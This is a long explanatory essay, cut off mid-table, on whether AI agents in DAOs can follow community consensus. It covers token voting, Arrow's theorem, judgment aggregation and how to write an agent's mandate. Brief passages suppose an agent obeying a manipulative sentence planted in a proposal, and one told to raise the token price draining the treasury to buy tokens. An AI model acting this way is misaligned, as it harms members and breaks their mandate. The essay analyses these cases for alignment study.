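# Whether AI agents in decentralized autonomous organisations can be kept aligned with community consensus

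## DAOs and the jobs AI agents do in them

A decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that holds money in common and whose members vote on what to do with it. Computer programs, rather than officers, carry out many of the decisions. The programs run on a blockchain, a transaction record that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can rewrite it. Many of the largest DAOs manage financial services such as exchanges and lending pools; others give grants or run social networks. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2025) counts more than 10,000 active DAOs with over 3.3 million voters. DAO treasuries grew from $520.7 million in January 2021 to $22.5 billion in March 2025.

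An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions as well as producing text. In DAOs such agents have summarised proposals and cast votes, and some projects would let them spend funds. Whether they can be trusted with this depends on how closely they follow the community consensus, meaning the collective preference of the members. (Blockchain engineers also use "consensus" for the technical agreement among computers that keeps the record in order, which is a different matter.)

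### From forum post to payment

Suppose a DAO runs a lending service, holds a few million dollars in its treasury and has issued 10 million governance tokens, which are tradable digital units that each carry a vote. One member wants the DAO to pay a firm $200,000 to check its code for security flaws.

The member first posts the firm, the price and the reasons on the DAO's public forum, where other members criticise the proposal for a week or two. Many DAOs then take a preliminary vote on Snapshot, a widely used platform that records votes off the blockchain. Voting there is free because members only sign a message from their wallet, the account that holds their tokens and opens only with a secret key. A Snapshot vote doesn't move money by itself, so if a DAO relies on Snapshot alone, someone with access to the treasury has to act on the result.

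If the preliminary vote goes well, the member submits a formal proposal to the DAO's governance contract. This is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written whenever someone sends it a valid request. The proposal contains an explanation for human readers and a machine instruction to send a given sum from the treasury to a given address. The contract executes only the instruction and doesn't check it against the explanation, so a voter who reads only the explanation is trusting that the two match.

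Voting is then open for several days. In the usual token-weighted vote, each member's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they hold or that others have delegated to them. A member who delegates lends their votes to another person or program, called the delegate, but keeps the tokens and can still sell them. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that the member can take the votes back at any time.

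In DAOs that use the same type of governance contract as the lending service Compound, tokens carry no votes until their holder delegates them, either to themselves or to someone else. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) examined 9,500 Compound votes and found that 1,732 came from wallets with no delegated tokens. Those votes did not count, although voting on the blockchain cost an average of $7.88 in network fees.

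When voting closes, the contract checks that the votes in favour outnumber those against and that the vote has reached a quorum, the minimum number of votes for a valid result. If the quorum is 400,000 and the payment draws 500,000 votes for and 200,000 against, it passes with the support of 5% of all tokens. *Social Choice Around Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Talmon, 2023) describes this combination of open proposals, majority vote and optional quorum as the most popular framework in use.

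The approved payment then enters a timelock, a compulsory delay of perhaps two days in which members who object can sell their tokens, withdraw their deposits or warn others. After that, anyone can send the request that triggers the transfer, and the treasury contract pays the firm without a treasurer's signature.

Some DAOs are less automated. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, two of the organisations Pahari and colleagues studied, elect councils of seven for six-month terms. The elections take place off the blockchain, and the outgoing council has to transfer control of a shared wallet manually.

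Automatic execution also carries a well-known risk, because the code runs exactly as written even if it contains a bug. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger et al., 2026) recounts how an attacker in 2016 exploited a bug in The DAO, an early investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and withdrew a large part of its money. Most of the Ethereum community agreed to rewrite the record and return the funds, but a minority refused on principle, and the blockchain split in two.

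### Who votes, and with how much

Few DAO members vote. Cong and colleagues put average participation at about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. On the four platforms in *Blockchain Governance* (2024), holders cast about 5% of tokens on a typical proposal. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a research review, cites a fall in active voters to 1% or 2% of those eligible.

Other figures are much higher, mainly because they use a different denominator. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) distinguishes between the share of token holders who vote, the share of delegates who vote, and the votes cast as a share of all delegated tokens. The last is usually the highest because delegates with a lot of voting power vote more often. For example, *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) reports that less than 10% of all Compound tokens, or 15% of those in circulation,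 take part in an average vote, while *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* gives Compound's average turnout as 33.25%.

These numbers may well be compatible. In September 2025, holders had activated only 19.2% of Compound's tokens for voting, according to Pahari and colleagues. If the 33.25% refers to activated tokens, it amounts to roughly 6% of the total supply. The studies cover different periods, so this calculation is only a plausibility check, but it suggests that a participation figure means very little without its denominator. Participation looks high on another measure in the Ethereum Name Service, a DAO that manages readable names for wallets. About 60% of its token holders have a say in an average vote, counting those whose delegates vote for them.

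Most of the votes that members do cast come from a few large wallets. Cong and colleagues find that the top tenth of voters account for 76.2% of the voting power used in decisions. *Blockchain Governance* measures concentration by the minimal quorum, which is the smallest group of voters who together cast at least half of the votes on a proposal. For most of the proposals examined, this group had three or four members, who could have decided the outcome if they agreed with one another.

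Pahari and colleagues measured the voting power available to holders, whether or not they used it. In 39 (81.3%) of the 48 active public DAOs they chose for having the largest treasuries on Ethereum, the top ten holders had more than half the voting power. The result may not hold for small DAOs, and wallets don't correspond exactly to people. One owner can spread tokens over many wallets, which hides concentration, while an exchange can keep thousands of customers' tokens in one wallet, which exaggerates it. According to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*, researchers at the European Central Bank also had the problem with exchanges, because they could not tell from their data which tokens exchanges own and which they keep for customers.

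Some of the concentration comes from rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons. In the 36 DAOs where holders must register before voting, Pahari and colleagues found that on average only 21% of eligible tokens were registered. Several DAOs require members to lock up their tokens for a time, so that nobody can buy votes, pass a harmful proposal and sell the next day. Many members dislike the lock, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary that keeps the votes and gives them a tradable substitute. One such intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in Curve, a large exchange. Delegation, which was meant to put idle votes to use, also often concentrates voting power.

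Talmon's simpler explanation for low turnout is that members have limited time, knowledge and attention, and voting directly on proposals takes a lot of all three. Tchuente (2026) found some statistical support for this in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, which followed DAOs quarter by quarter. Past a certain level of activity, additional proposals bring out fewer additional voters.

AI agents are supposed to fill this gap. A program can read every proposal in every DAO its owner belongs to, at any hour. But it cannot change who owns the tokens, which limits what better turnout could achieve. According to figures from Pahari and colleagues, ten holders voting together could win in 39 of the 48 DAOs even if every other wallet with voting power took part. Only bringing in tokens that now have no vote might dilute these holders' power.

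### Four jobs for an agent

Discussions of "AI governance" in DAOs tend to conflate several jobs that require different kinds of trust. The audit payment can illustrate the differences between them.

An adviser reads the proposal and the forum thread, then tells a member what the payment is for, what the objections are and perhaps how to vote. It should follow the preference of whoever asked. Advising is the safest of the four jobs because a human still casts the vote, but it can do harm. A member who reads only the summary will not notice what it left out, and if thousands of members rely on the same adviser, they will all miss the same information.

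A personal agent votes or argues for one member. If that member thinks the DAO spends too much on consultants, the agent should vote against the audit, even if most of the community supports it or it is a good idea. The agent represents only that member, and the vote balances the member's views against everyone else's. Once the member delegates votes to it, the agent can cast them without asking, but it cannot spend treasury funds or sell the member's tokens. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed such agents.

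A community agent, which votes or recommends for the DAO as a whole, has a harder job than a personal agent because it should follow the community consensus, which no single member can state with authority. Depending on the DAO, the agent may only be able to publish a recommendation on the audit, or it may be able to cast, on its own, a block of votes that the DAO has assigned to it. Members who disagree with its vote cannot correct it by changing their own settings, as the owner of a personal agent could.

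An executing agent acts after the DAO has made a decision. The DAO might authorise it to pay the auditors in instalments as the work arrives, or to adjust the interest rate on loans within a set range. It should follow that decision, not its own estimate of what members would like today. Because it can move money or change settings within its limits without another vote, its mistakes have the most immediate consequences.

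An agent's job doesn't determine how independently it acts. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, grades agents as assistive, semi-automatic or automatic. A personal agent, for example, could draft a ballot for its owner to sign, or it could vote without waiting for approval. The survey also describes permission as a rule that allows or denies a transaction based on the agent, the transaction itself and the current state of the blockchain. Under such a rule, an executing agent with a monthly cap could pay the auditors' first instalment but have the second blocked because the month's budget had run out.

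Most of the early ventures did not last. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a post on a personal blog, describes an advisory service, x23.ai, that covered 29 DAOs, and more than 200 agents on the Event Horizon platform that handled over $204 million in delegated votes at their peak. The post dates the collapse of this first wave to between September 2025 and March 2026. This is one practitioner's account, and the failure of a business is weak evidence about whether its agents voted as their members wished.

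### Acting for someone else

Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. The agent usually knows more about the task and may want something different, so the principal needs some combination of incentives, monitoring and limits to keep the agent acting in its interest. Shareholders have this problem with managers. Cong and colleagues note that one attraction of DAOs is that owners decide directly and so might need fewer agents.

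In practice, the problem came back with delegates and proposal managers. The same paper estimates that proposal managers who bought tokens before a proposal appeared earned 9.5% more, after adjusting for the market, than if they had bought shortly afterwards, and interprets this as insider trading.

An AI agent has no savings to invest, although the company that built it may hold tokens. The more common worry is that the agent will pursue the wrong goal without any motive, because its instructions were vague or its training gave it habits its principal does not want. The usual remedies, such as a bonus or the threat of dismissal, have little effect on a program.

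Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations*, argue that a self-governing organisation cannot rely on outsiders to enforce its contracts, so each contract must either enforce itself or rest on the value that both sides place on continuing the relationship. Their model concerns human members, but it implies that if an AI agent places no value on the relationship, the DAO is left mainly with self-enforcing controls, such as spending caps and expiry dates. Ferreira and Li also conclude that the best structure for such an organisation is centralised, because autonomy, decentralisation and efficiency conflict. On that view, a DAO needs some of the concentration described above to operate efficiently.

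For a DAO that uses an agent, the path from what people want to what happens has five stages:

members' preferences → a collective preference → a written mandate → an agent's choice → an executed act

The mandate is the set of instructions and limits under which the agent works. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a shorter chain for a single user, in which an intention becomes a program that turns inputs into an output. They point out that the user may have reason to distrust any of these links. A DAO has a further difficulty because a crowd must first arrive at an intention.

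Each step can fail. A vote meant to turn members' preferences into a collective preference may record only the views of the few who turned out, and with three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The mandate may then misstate the collective preference. For example, members who wanted a thorough audit might instruct the agent to pay "on receipt of a report", and the firm might send two pages. Finally, the agent may make a choice that departs from the mandate because it misreads the proposal or obeys a sentence that someone planted there to manipulate it.

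A sound decision can still fail when it is carried out if a setting is wrong. Xia and colleagues cite the lending service Moonwell, which lost $1.78 million after a misconfiguration in its oracle, the component that supplies a smart contract with outside data such as prices. A code change related to the oracle was labelled as co-authored by an AI tool. Moonwell's own review did not blame AI-written code, so the case is evidence of a failure in execution, but AI's role in it remains unclear.

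Blockchain technology gives its strongest assurances about this last step. Allen and colleagues write that a trusted computer, which may be a blockchain or specialised hardware, can show that a particular program ran on particular inputs and produced a particular output. It can also show that a piece of data came from a named source, though not that the source was right. It cannot show that the program reflects what its users intended. For example, if the auditors collect $200,000 for their two pages, the blockchain will record the payment as valid.

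## What counts as the consensus of a community

An agent can follow a DAO's consensus only if someone has told it how to determine that consensus. Counting votes is the obvious method, but several ways of counting them are defensible, and they can lead to different decisions.

Suppose the lending service has to choose a plan for its treasury. Plan A keeps the money in reserve, plan B spends some of it on security, and plan C spends most of it on attracting new users. The members who vote hold 100 tokens between them and fall into three blocs:

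| Bloc | Tokens | Wallets | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large holders | 40 | 2 | A > B > C |
| Security bloc | 35 | 300 | B > C > A |
| Growth bloc | 25 | 200 | C > A > B |

The growth bloc ranks B last even though it lies between the other two plans. Its members might think that a half-funded effort wastes money, so a DAO that won't spend heavily should save.

### Tokens and wallets

In a token-weighted vote between A and B, A wins by 65 to 35, because the large holders and the growth bloc both prefer it. B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. These results form a cycle, so whichever plan the agent picks, holders of at least 60% of the tokens would prefer a specific alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering this paradox in 1785. It can occur even when every voter's ranking is consistent.

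Plan B clearly wins a headcount vote, beating A by 300 wallets to 202 and C by 302 to 200. An agent instructed to follow the wallets should therefore carry out plan B, while one instructed to follow the tokens has no clear winner to follow.

The usual argument for counting tokens is that people with more at stake should have more say. Allen and colleagues note the common objection that this is plutocratic, because concentrated wealth becomes concentrated power. A headcount treats members as equals, but only if each has one wallet. The two large holders could spread their tokens over 501 wallets and outvote everyone else.

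Most DAO ballots wouldn't reveal the cycle. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) examined 127,281 Snapshot proposals from October 2020 to November 2023. About 93% let each voter choose only one option, and 0.71% asked for a ranking. Many were yes-or-no questions, for which a ranking would add nothing. But if the lending service used a single-choice ballot for its three plans, A would win with 40 tokens, and the record wouldn't show that the holders of 60 tokens prefer C to A. An agent that inferred the community's preferences from past results would conclude that the community wants A.

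### Silence, discussion and near-unanimity

The members who didn't vote might have changed the result. Suppose the 100 tokens in the example are a tenth of the total, which would be a respectable turnout for a DAO. A leads B by 30 tokens. If the holders of the other 900 tokens favoured B by 466 to 434, or about 52% to 48%, B would have the majority.

DAOs already interpret silence in different ways. Under a quorum rule, a proposal fails if turnout is too low. Talmon describes what the software project Aragon calls optimistic governance, in which a proposal passes unless a member challenges it, so silence counts as consent. Talmon also discusses juries, in which a random sample of members decides for everyone and each member has fewer decisions to study. A jury could represent the silent majority better than a vote of enthusiasts, although the DAO would still have to decide whether to sample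 people or tokens.

An agent might instead predict how absent members would have voted and count those votes. But some members abstain on purpose. Balietti and colleagues cite theoretical work on voters who know little about a question and abstain so that better-informed people can decide it. Adding their predicted votes would defeat that purpose.

Consensus could also mean the view that members would reach after discussing the question. Discussion can remove a cycle without producing agreement on the best plan. Suppose it convinces the growth bloc that some spending is better than none, so the bloc now ranks the plans C > B > A. The bloc still prefers C, but B beats A by 60 tokens to 40 and beats C by 75 to 25. B also wins by headcount.

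This works because all three blocs now place the plans on a line from low to high spending. Each has a favourite point and likes plans less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, majority votes between pairs of options always produce a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. In the example, the middle tokens on the line belong to the security bloc, so its favourite wins.

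The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves preferences in this direction. Discussion may not have this effect when people disagree about what the question is. An agent that acts on a predicted discussion could also overrule a real vote because of a conversation that never happened, and members would have no way to check its prediction.

A DAO could avoid many of these difficulties by acting only when nearly everyone agrees, but then it would seldom act. With a two-thirds threshold, the only result that still holds from the original example is B's victory over C, which doesn't settle whether to adopt A or B. Requiring near-unanimity protects members from changes they oppose, but it also lets a small group keep an arrangement that most members dislike.

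DAO votes often look close to unanimous. According to earlier research that Balietti and colleagues cite, Compound proposals received an average of 88.6% of votes in favour, with a median of 97.7%. These figures cover only proposals that reached a formal vote. Proposers often revise or abandon ideas that do badly on the forum, which partly explains the high approval.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

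The cycle might seem to be a defect of voting on pairs of options, which a cleverer method could fix. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is much more general. He considered procedures that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a collective ranking, and asked whether any of them could meet five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
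- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

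With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails the social ordering condition, as the treasury example shows. Other methods avoid cycles but fail another condition.

The Borda count, for example, violates independence. With three options, it awards two points for a first place and one for a second. If each token counts as one vote, plan B gets 110 points, A gets 105 and C gets 85, so B wins. If the sponsor of plan C then withdraws it, A beats B by 65 to 35, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

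Scholars disagree about whether that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerry Mackie's objection that an option on the ballot is hardly irrelevant, so voters' opinions of it are legitimate information. Iain McLean defends the condition because methods that violate it invite manipulation. In the example, the large holders could cast 10 of their 40 tokens for the false ranking A > C > B. The totals would become 105 for A, 100 for B and 95 for C, and their favourite would win.

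For an AI agent, the theorem means that no general method can turn members' rankings into a collective ranking and always satisfy these five conditions. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in what rankings can determine.

A community can still have a collective preference, because the theorem concerns procedures that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and many actual combinations cause no trouble. The theorem also assumes that the procedure receives only rankings. If members grade each plan on a shared scale, the agent has more information and the impossibility no longer follows, although members may disagree about what a grade means.

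It also does not apply to a choice between two options. This exception matters because *Slaying the Dragon* describes a token-weighted yes-or-no vote as the most common scheme in DAOs. Still, a series of such votes can reproduce the cycle. If plan A is in force, a proposal to replace it with C passes by 60 to 40. A later proposal to replace C with B passes by 75 to 25, and another to return to A passes by 65 to 35. An executing agent that faithfully carried out each decision would move the treasury from A to C to B and back to A.

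Coherent voting results don't always reflect a consensus either. If one member held 51 of the 100 tokens and had a definite ranking of the options, token-weighted votes would reproduce that ranking every time. The agent would receive consistent instructions, but they would reflect only that member's preferences.

An agent whose votes always match the outcome might be leading the community or copying it, and an observer can't tell which from the match alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary conformist called Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of the person next to him. Because two votes make a majority, Zelig always wins and counts as a "dictator" in Arrow's technical sense, although he is only a follower.

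Some theorists, following William Riker, conclude from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Their critics answer that no procedure needs to satisfy all five of Arrow's conditions. Arrow called the conditions value judgments and recognised that some are undesirable in some situations. For DAOs, the critics have the better case, because a DAO can decide which condition to give up. The agent can't choose for the community without imposing its own value judgment.

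### Reasons and verdicts

Yes-or-no questions cause a different problem when they depend on one another. Suppose a DAO will fund a project only if it is both affordable and useful, and three members with equal votes judge it as follows:

| Member | Affordable? | Useful? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

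Each member's views are consistent, but majorities agree that the project is affordable and that it is useful, while a majority also votes against funding it. An agent given the majority views on affordability and usefulness will fund the project, while one given only the funding vote will refuse. An agent given all three results has contradictory instructions. Weighting votes by tokens doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. If members 1, 2 and 3 hold 40, 35 and 25 tokens, they agree by 75 to 25 that the project is affordable and by 65 to 35 that it is useful, but still reject funding by 60 to 40.

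List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Their first example comes from contract law, where a court should find a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

Their workplace example is more troubling. Three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these three claims, so each claim has a two-to-one majority. If the majority view on each claim settles the decision, all three must give up the pay rise, although all three oppose doing so. An agent that decided this way about members' own money would be hard to defend. It might be easier to defend if the DAO owed outsiders a decision by published criteria, as it would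 when judging grant applications.

List and Pettit prove that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider groups that judge at least two separate claims, such as "affordable" and "useful", along with the combined claim that both are true. The group's judgments should be complete, which means that it accepts or rejects every claim. They should also be consistent and include everything that follows from them. No method can guarantee this while meeting three further conditions:

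- Universal domain: the method accepts any combination of individually rational judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- Systematicity: the same pattern of support leads to the same collective answer on every claim.

Their companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, explains that this theorem and Arrow's are related but that neither is a trivial consequence of the other. A DAO that avoids Arrow's problem by asking only yes-or-no questions may therefore still face this one.

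Groups get around the theorem by relaxing one of its requirements. They can, for example, give some questions priority by voting on the reasons and letting the answers determine the verdict. That requires agreement on which questions come first, but members may reason in different orders. One may conclude that the project deserves funding because it is useful and affordable, while another is so sure that it doesn't deserve funding that they start to doubt its usefulness.

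A group can also appoint someone to settle contradictions, subject to appeal. If a DAO gave this job to a community agent, the agent would have discretion in the cases that members' instructions don't settle.

A third option is to accept only claims with a large majority. List and Pettit report that, for *k* questions, a threshold of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees consistency. The project involves three questions, so the threshold is more than two-thirds. None of the answers in the table reaches it, so the group has no view about whether the project is affordable, useful or worth funding. Requiring unanimity would be worse. List and Pettit warn that in most situations a group that could decide only with significant agreement would be in "a state of suspended animation".

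### Who sets the question

The person who writes the ballot can sometimes choose the result, even when every vote is fair and the members' preferences stay the same. In the treasury example, plan C wins if the DAO votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C. Plan A wins if the DAO starts with B against C, and plan B wins if it starts with C against A.

Balietti and colleagues looked for signs of this sort of influence on Snapshot, where the author of a proposal writes and orders the options and can also vote. Options that the author voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options. Options that expressed approval had an advantage of 27.1 points, and options listed first had an advantage of 7.7 points over those listed second.

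Some of a proposal author's advantage comes from their own tokens. Among proposals in which the author and at least one other person with voting power took part, the advantage was 45.6 points, and it fell to 29.7 when the researchers removed the author's votes. It was also smaller in the largest financial DAOs, at 27 to 33 points.

This doesn't prove that proposal authors persuade anyone. They may know from the forum which option is popular, or they may simply write good proposals. But they don't usually wait to see who is winning. In proposals with at least ten voters, the author cast the first vote 54.2% of the time. Balietti and colleagues caution against automatically interpreting a lopsided result as broad consensus. They suggest showing the author's share of the vote separately, randomising the order of options and hiding running totals until the vote closes where herding is a concern.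 An agent that learns from past votes risks learning to agree with whoever writes the proposals.

### Strong preferences and vulnerable minorities

Rankings also leave out how much people care. The large holders might think plan C would ruin the DAO, while the growth bloc might prefer it only slightly. Arrow excluded this information because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's.

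Some DAOs try to measure consensus through conviction voting, in which members lock tokens in support of a proposal and their votes gain weight the longer the tokens stay there. This rewards commitment, but Allen and colleagues point out that it also makes it harder for a DAO to change direction quickly.

Quadratic voting, in the form they describe, makes a member's voting power proportional to the square root of their tokens. If each bloc in the treasury example spreads its tokens evenly over its wallets, the large holders have about 5% of the voting power instead of 40%, and plan B wins. But if the two large holders divided their 40 tokens equally among 2,000 wallets, they would have about 62% of the voting power and could impose plan A. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to identify wallets that belong to the same person, and Allen and colleagues describe the existing methods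 as imperfect.

Minorities need a different kind of protection, because preferences alone may not show whether a decision wrongs them. Suppose holders of 60 tokens vote to take $1 million from holders of the other 40. The minority might have stolen the money from the treasury or deposited it themselves, and the votes would be the same in either case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rich man and a poor man, each of whom wants more for himself. A rule that considers only their preferences has to treat taking from the rich man the same as taking from the poor man. An agent can distinguish such cases only if its mandate includes something besides members' preferences, such as a ban on touching their deposits regardless of the vote.

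Many DAOs have a security council, a small group that can overturn a vote if it suspects fraud or a takeover. Dissatisfied members may be able to leave and start a separate DAO. Both groups could then claim to be the community that the original DAO's AI agent serves.

### Consensus at what date

Even a well-defined token-weighted consensus can change without any member changing their mind. If the large holders sell 20 tokens to the security bloc, that bloc will have 55 of the 100 tokens, and plan B will beat both its rivals. An agent therefore needs to know whether to follow the members who voted in March or those who hold the tokens when it acts in June.

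Talmon finds that existing theory offers little help in defining the consensus of a DAO, where members come and go and anyone may propose a change at any time. Researchers who study communities that make a series of decisions usually assume that the same people vote each time and that decisions come at separate moments. Talmon sketches a model in which each member has an ideal value for some setting, such as a fee, at every moment, and a rule combines these into a collective value that also varies over time. An agent could in principle follow this value as it changes, but members would have to keep telling it what they want.

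Old decisions can also conflict with new ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority could support the first two policies and oppose the third. If a DAO did the same with its fees and grants, an agent that treated each vote separately would end up with commitments the treasury couldn't pay for. It would need either a rule for which decision takes precedence or a way to refer the conflict back to the members.

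### Social choice and AI alignment

Social choice theory is the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, and AI researchers have begun to apply it to language models. Many models learn how to behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, a scoring function learns from those judgments, and the model is then trained to give answers that score highly. When people disagree, this process has to combine their preferences somehow, even if its designers didn't think of it as a vote.

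Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should make these decisions explicitly. They suggest that social choice theory can help determine who should give feedback, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. Their position paper does not show that this approach produces better models. They also acknowledge the worry that inconsistent feedback from a diverse group could lead to inconsistent behaviour.

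*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have found conditions under which existing alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of collective decisions.

The treasury cycle shows how this can happen. Suppose the three plans were answers from a language model, and the people judging them had the same preferences as the blocs. A scoring function must give each answer a number. Numbers can't form a cycle, so the scores will contradict at least one of the three majorities. A model trained on those scores would then appear to have a settled view, which would hide the disagreement.

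Allen and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment involving the AI company Anthropic in which participants proposed principles for a model and voted on them. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set of principles. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model followed the participants' collective preference, which might have differed from the researchers' measure of bias.

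Google DeepMind used language models to write statements that people with different opinions could endorse, and tested several formulas for combining their preferences. OpenAI funded similar work. According to Allen and colleagues, these experiments faced frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty in combining views on polarising issues. A DAO that asks its members to instruct an agent should expect much the same problems.

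A community can respond to these difficulties by choosing a fair procedure, even if no perfect one exists. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* similarly describes alignment as establishing fair principles for incorporating people's different values. On this view, an agent has to apply a rule that members adopted beforehand and can change, rather than discover what the community really wants.

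For the treasury, members might agree to rank the plans and weight the rankings by token holdings on a fixed date. If the result is a cycle, the agent leaves the money where it is and asks for another discussion. Some members will dislike the outcome, but anyone can check whether the agent followed the rule, whereas they couldn't check a claim that it had understood the will of the community.

The weakness of this response is that members first have to choose the procedure. If they vote on it by tokens, large holders may well prefer to keep counting tokens, and a headcount would let smaller holders favour themselves too. Talmon observes that most DAOs begin with simple rules that put a few people in charge, and that their later attempts to become more democratic don't always succeed. An agent that faithfully applies such rules will serve the community only as well as the rules do.

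## Writing the community's will into instructions for an agent

An agent needs a mandate it can apply to any new proposal. DAOs and researchers have tried or proposed four forms: a numerical target, a list of weighted criteria, a constitution in prose, and a body of past decisions. A DAO can combine them, but each leaves something different for the agent to work out.

### Numerical targets

A numerical target consists of a quantity, a source of data and a period. The lending service might tell its agent to raise the price of the governance token as far as possible within 90 days, measured by the average price on several exchanges. The agent estimates how each option would affect the price and picks the one it expects to raise the price most. DAO-AI, an experimental voting agent, had a similar instruction to maximise growth.

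An agent told to raise the token price may neglect the service, even though a well-run service attracts users and investors then pay more for its tokens. Suppose the treasury holds $3 million, and the agent estimates that the $200,000 audit would raise the price by 1%, looser lending standards by 5% as new borrowers arrive, and spending the whole treasury on the DAO's own tokens by 20%. It buys the tokens. The price rises, but the service has no audit and no reserves when borrowers default four months later.

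If the agent had only been choosing between two auditors, ranking them by their effect on the price might have given much the same result as asking members. The problem is that the agent can search a wider range of actions, and some of those raise the price without improving the service. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A more capable agent would probably find more such actions. A two-year period would catch the defaults, but by then the state of the crypto market might affect the price more than the agent's decisions did.

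A similar target appears in the rules of NEAR, a blockchain whose token holders get votes in a system called the House of Stake by locking NEAR tokens in exchange for veNEAR. The interim constitution, *NEAR House of Stake*, lists maximising the amount of NEAR and veNEAR in the system as a way to build legitimacy. An agent with only this goal could persuade a few rich holders to lock more tokens. The locked amount would rise, but legitimacy might well fall, because voting power is already concentrated. According to a forum post, *Key Principles for HoS Constitutional Documents and our Roadmap in 2026*, one of the five largest delegates outweighs 340 of the 355 delegates combined.

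The interim constitution also calls for broad community participation and lists "anti-mandates", such as making grants for their own sake. These help, but an agent would still have to judge how to weigh broad participation against the number of locked tokens. Numbers are safer as limits than as goals. If the mandate is to keep at least $1 million in reserve, for example, the agent gains nothing by adding more once the reserve reaches that amount.

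### Gaps in the mandate

Members could respond to the token purchase by forbidding it, then forbid looser lending standards, and so on. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such a list would never be finished by comparing an AI's instructions to a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party should do in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing down what they can foresee is expensive, and a court may be unable to verify some of the things they care about.

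One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply terms that the contract leaves out.

The audit mandate has gaps of this kind. An instruction to pay the firm when the report arrives doesn't cover what the agent should do if a competitor buys the firm halfway through the audit, or if the firm's chief auditor leaves. The agent can't avoid deciding, because holding back the money is also a decision. Unless the mandate names a person or a procedure to settle such cases, the agent will settle them by default.

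Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer a research framework rather than an experiment. Their robot is simpler than current language models, which have learned a great deal about human customs from text and would probably avoid breaking the vase. But that knowledge is about people in general, so an agent may not know whether a particular community regards hiring a delegate's former employer as corrupt. A DAO may also lack a court to fill gaps in its instructions afterwards, which is why Ferreira and Li put so much weight on self-enforcing contracts.

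### Weighted criteria

A list of weighted criteria states some of the trade-offs in advance. Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, adapt a method from design research called Question-Option-Criteria. The question is usually whether to approve a proposal, and the options are yes and no. The criteria are the things the DAO cares about. Each criterion *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ of up to 100, and each option *k* receives a score *e*(*k*, *j*) from 0 to 100 for how well it satisfies that criterion. The total for an option is:

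*S*(*k*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × *e*(*k*, *j*)

In other words, the agent multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. For the audit, the numbers might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 40 | 90 | 30 |
| Healthy treasury | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Growth in users | 20 | 40 | 50 |

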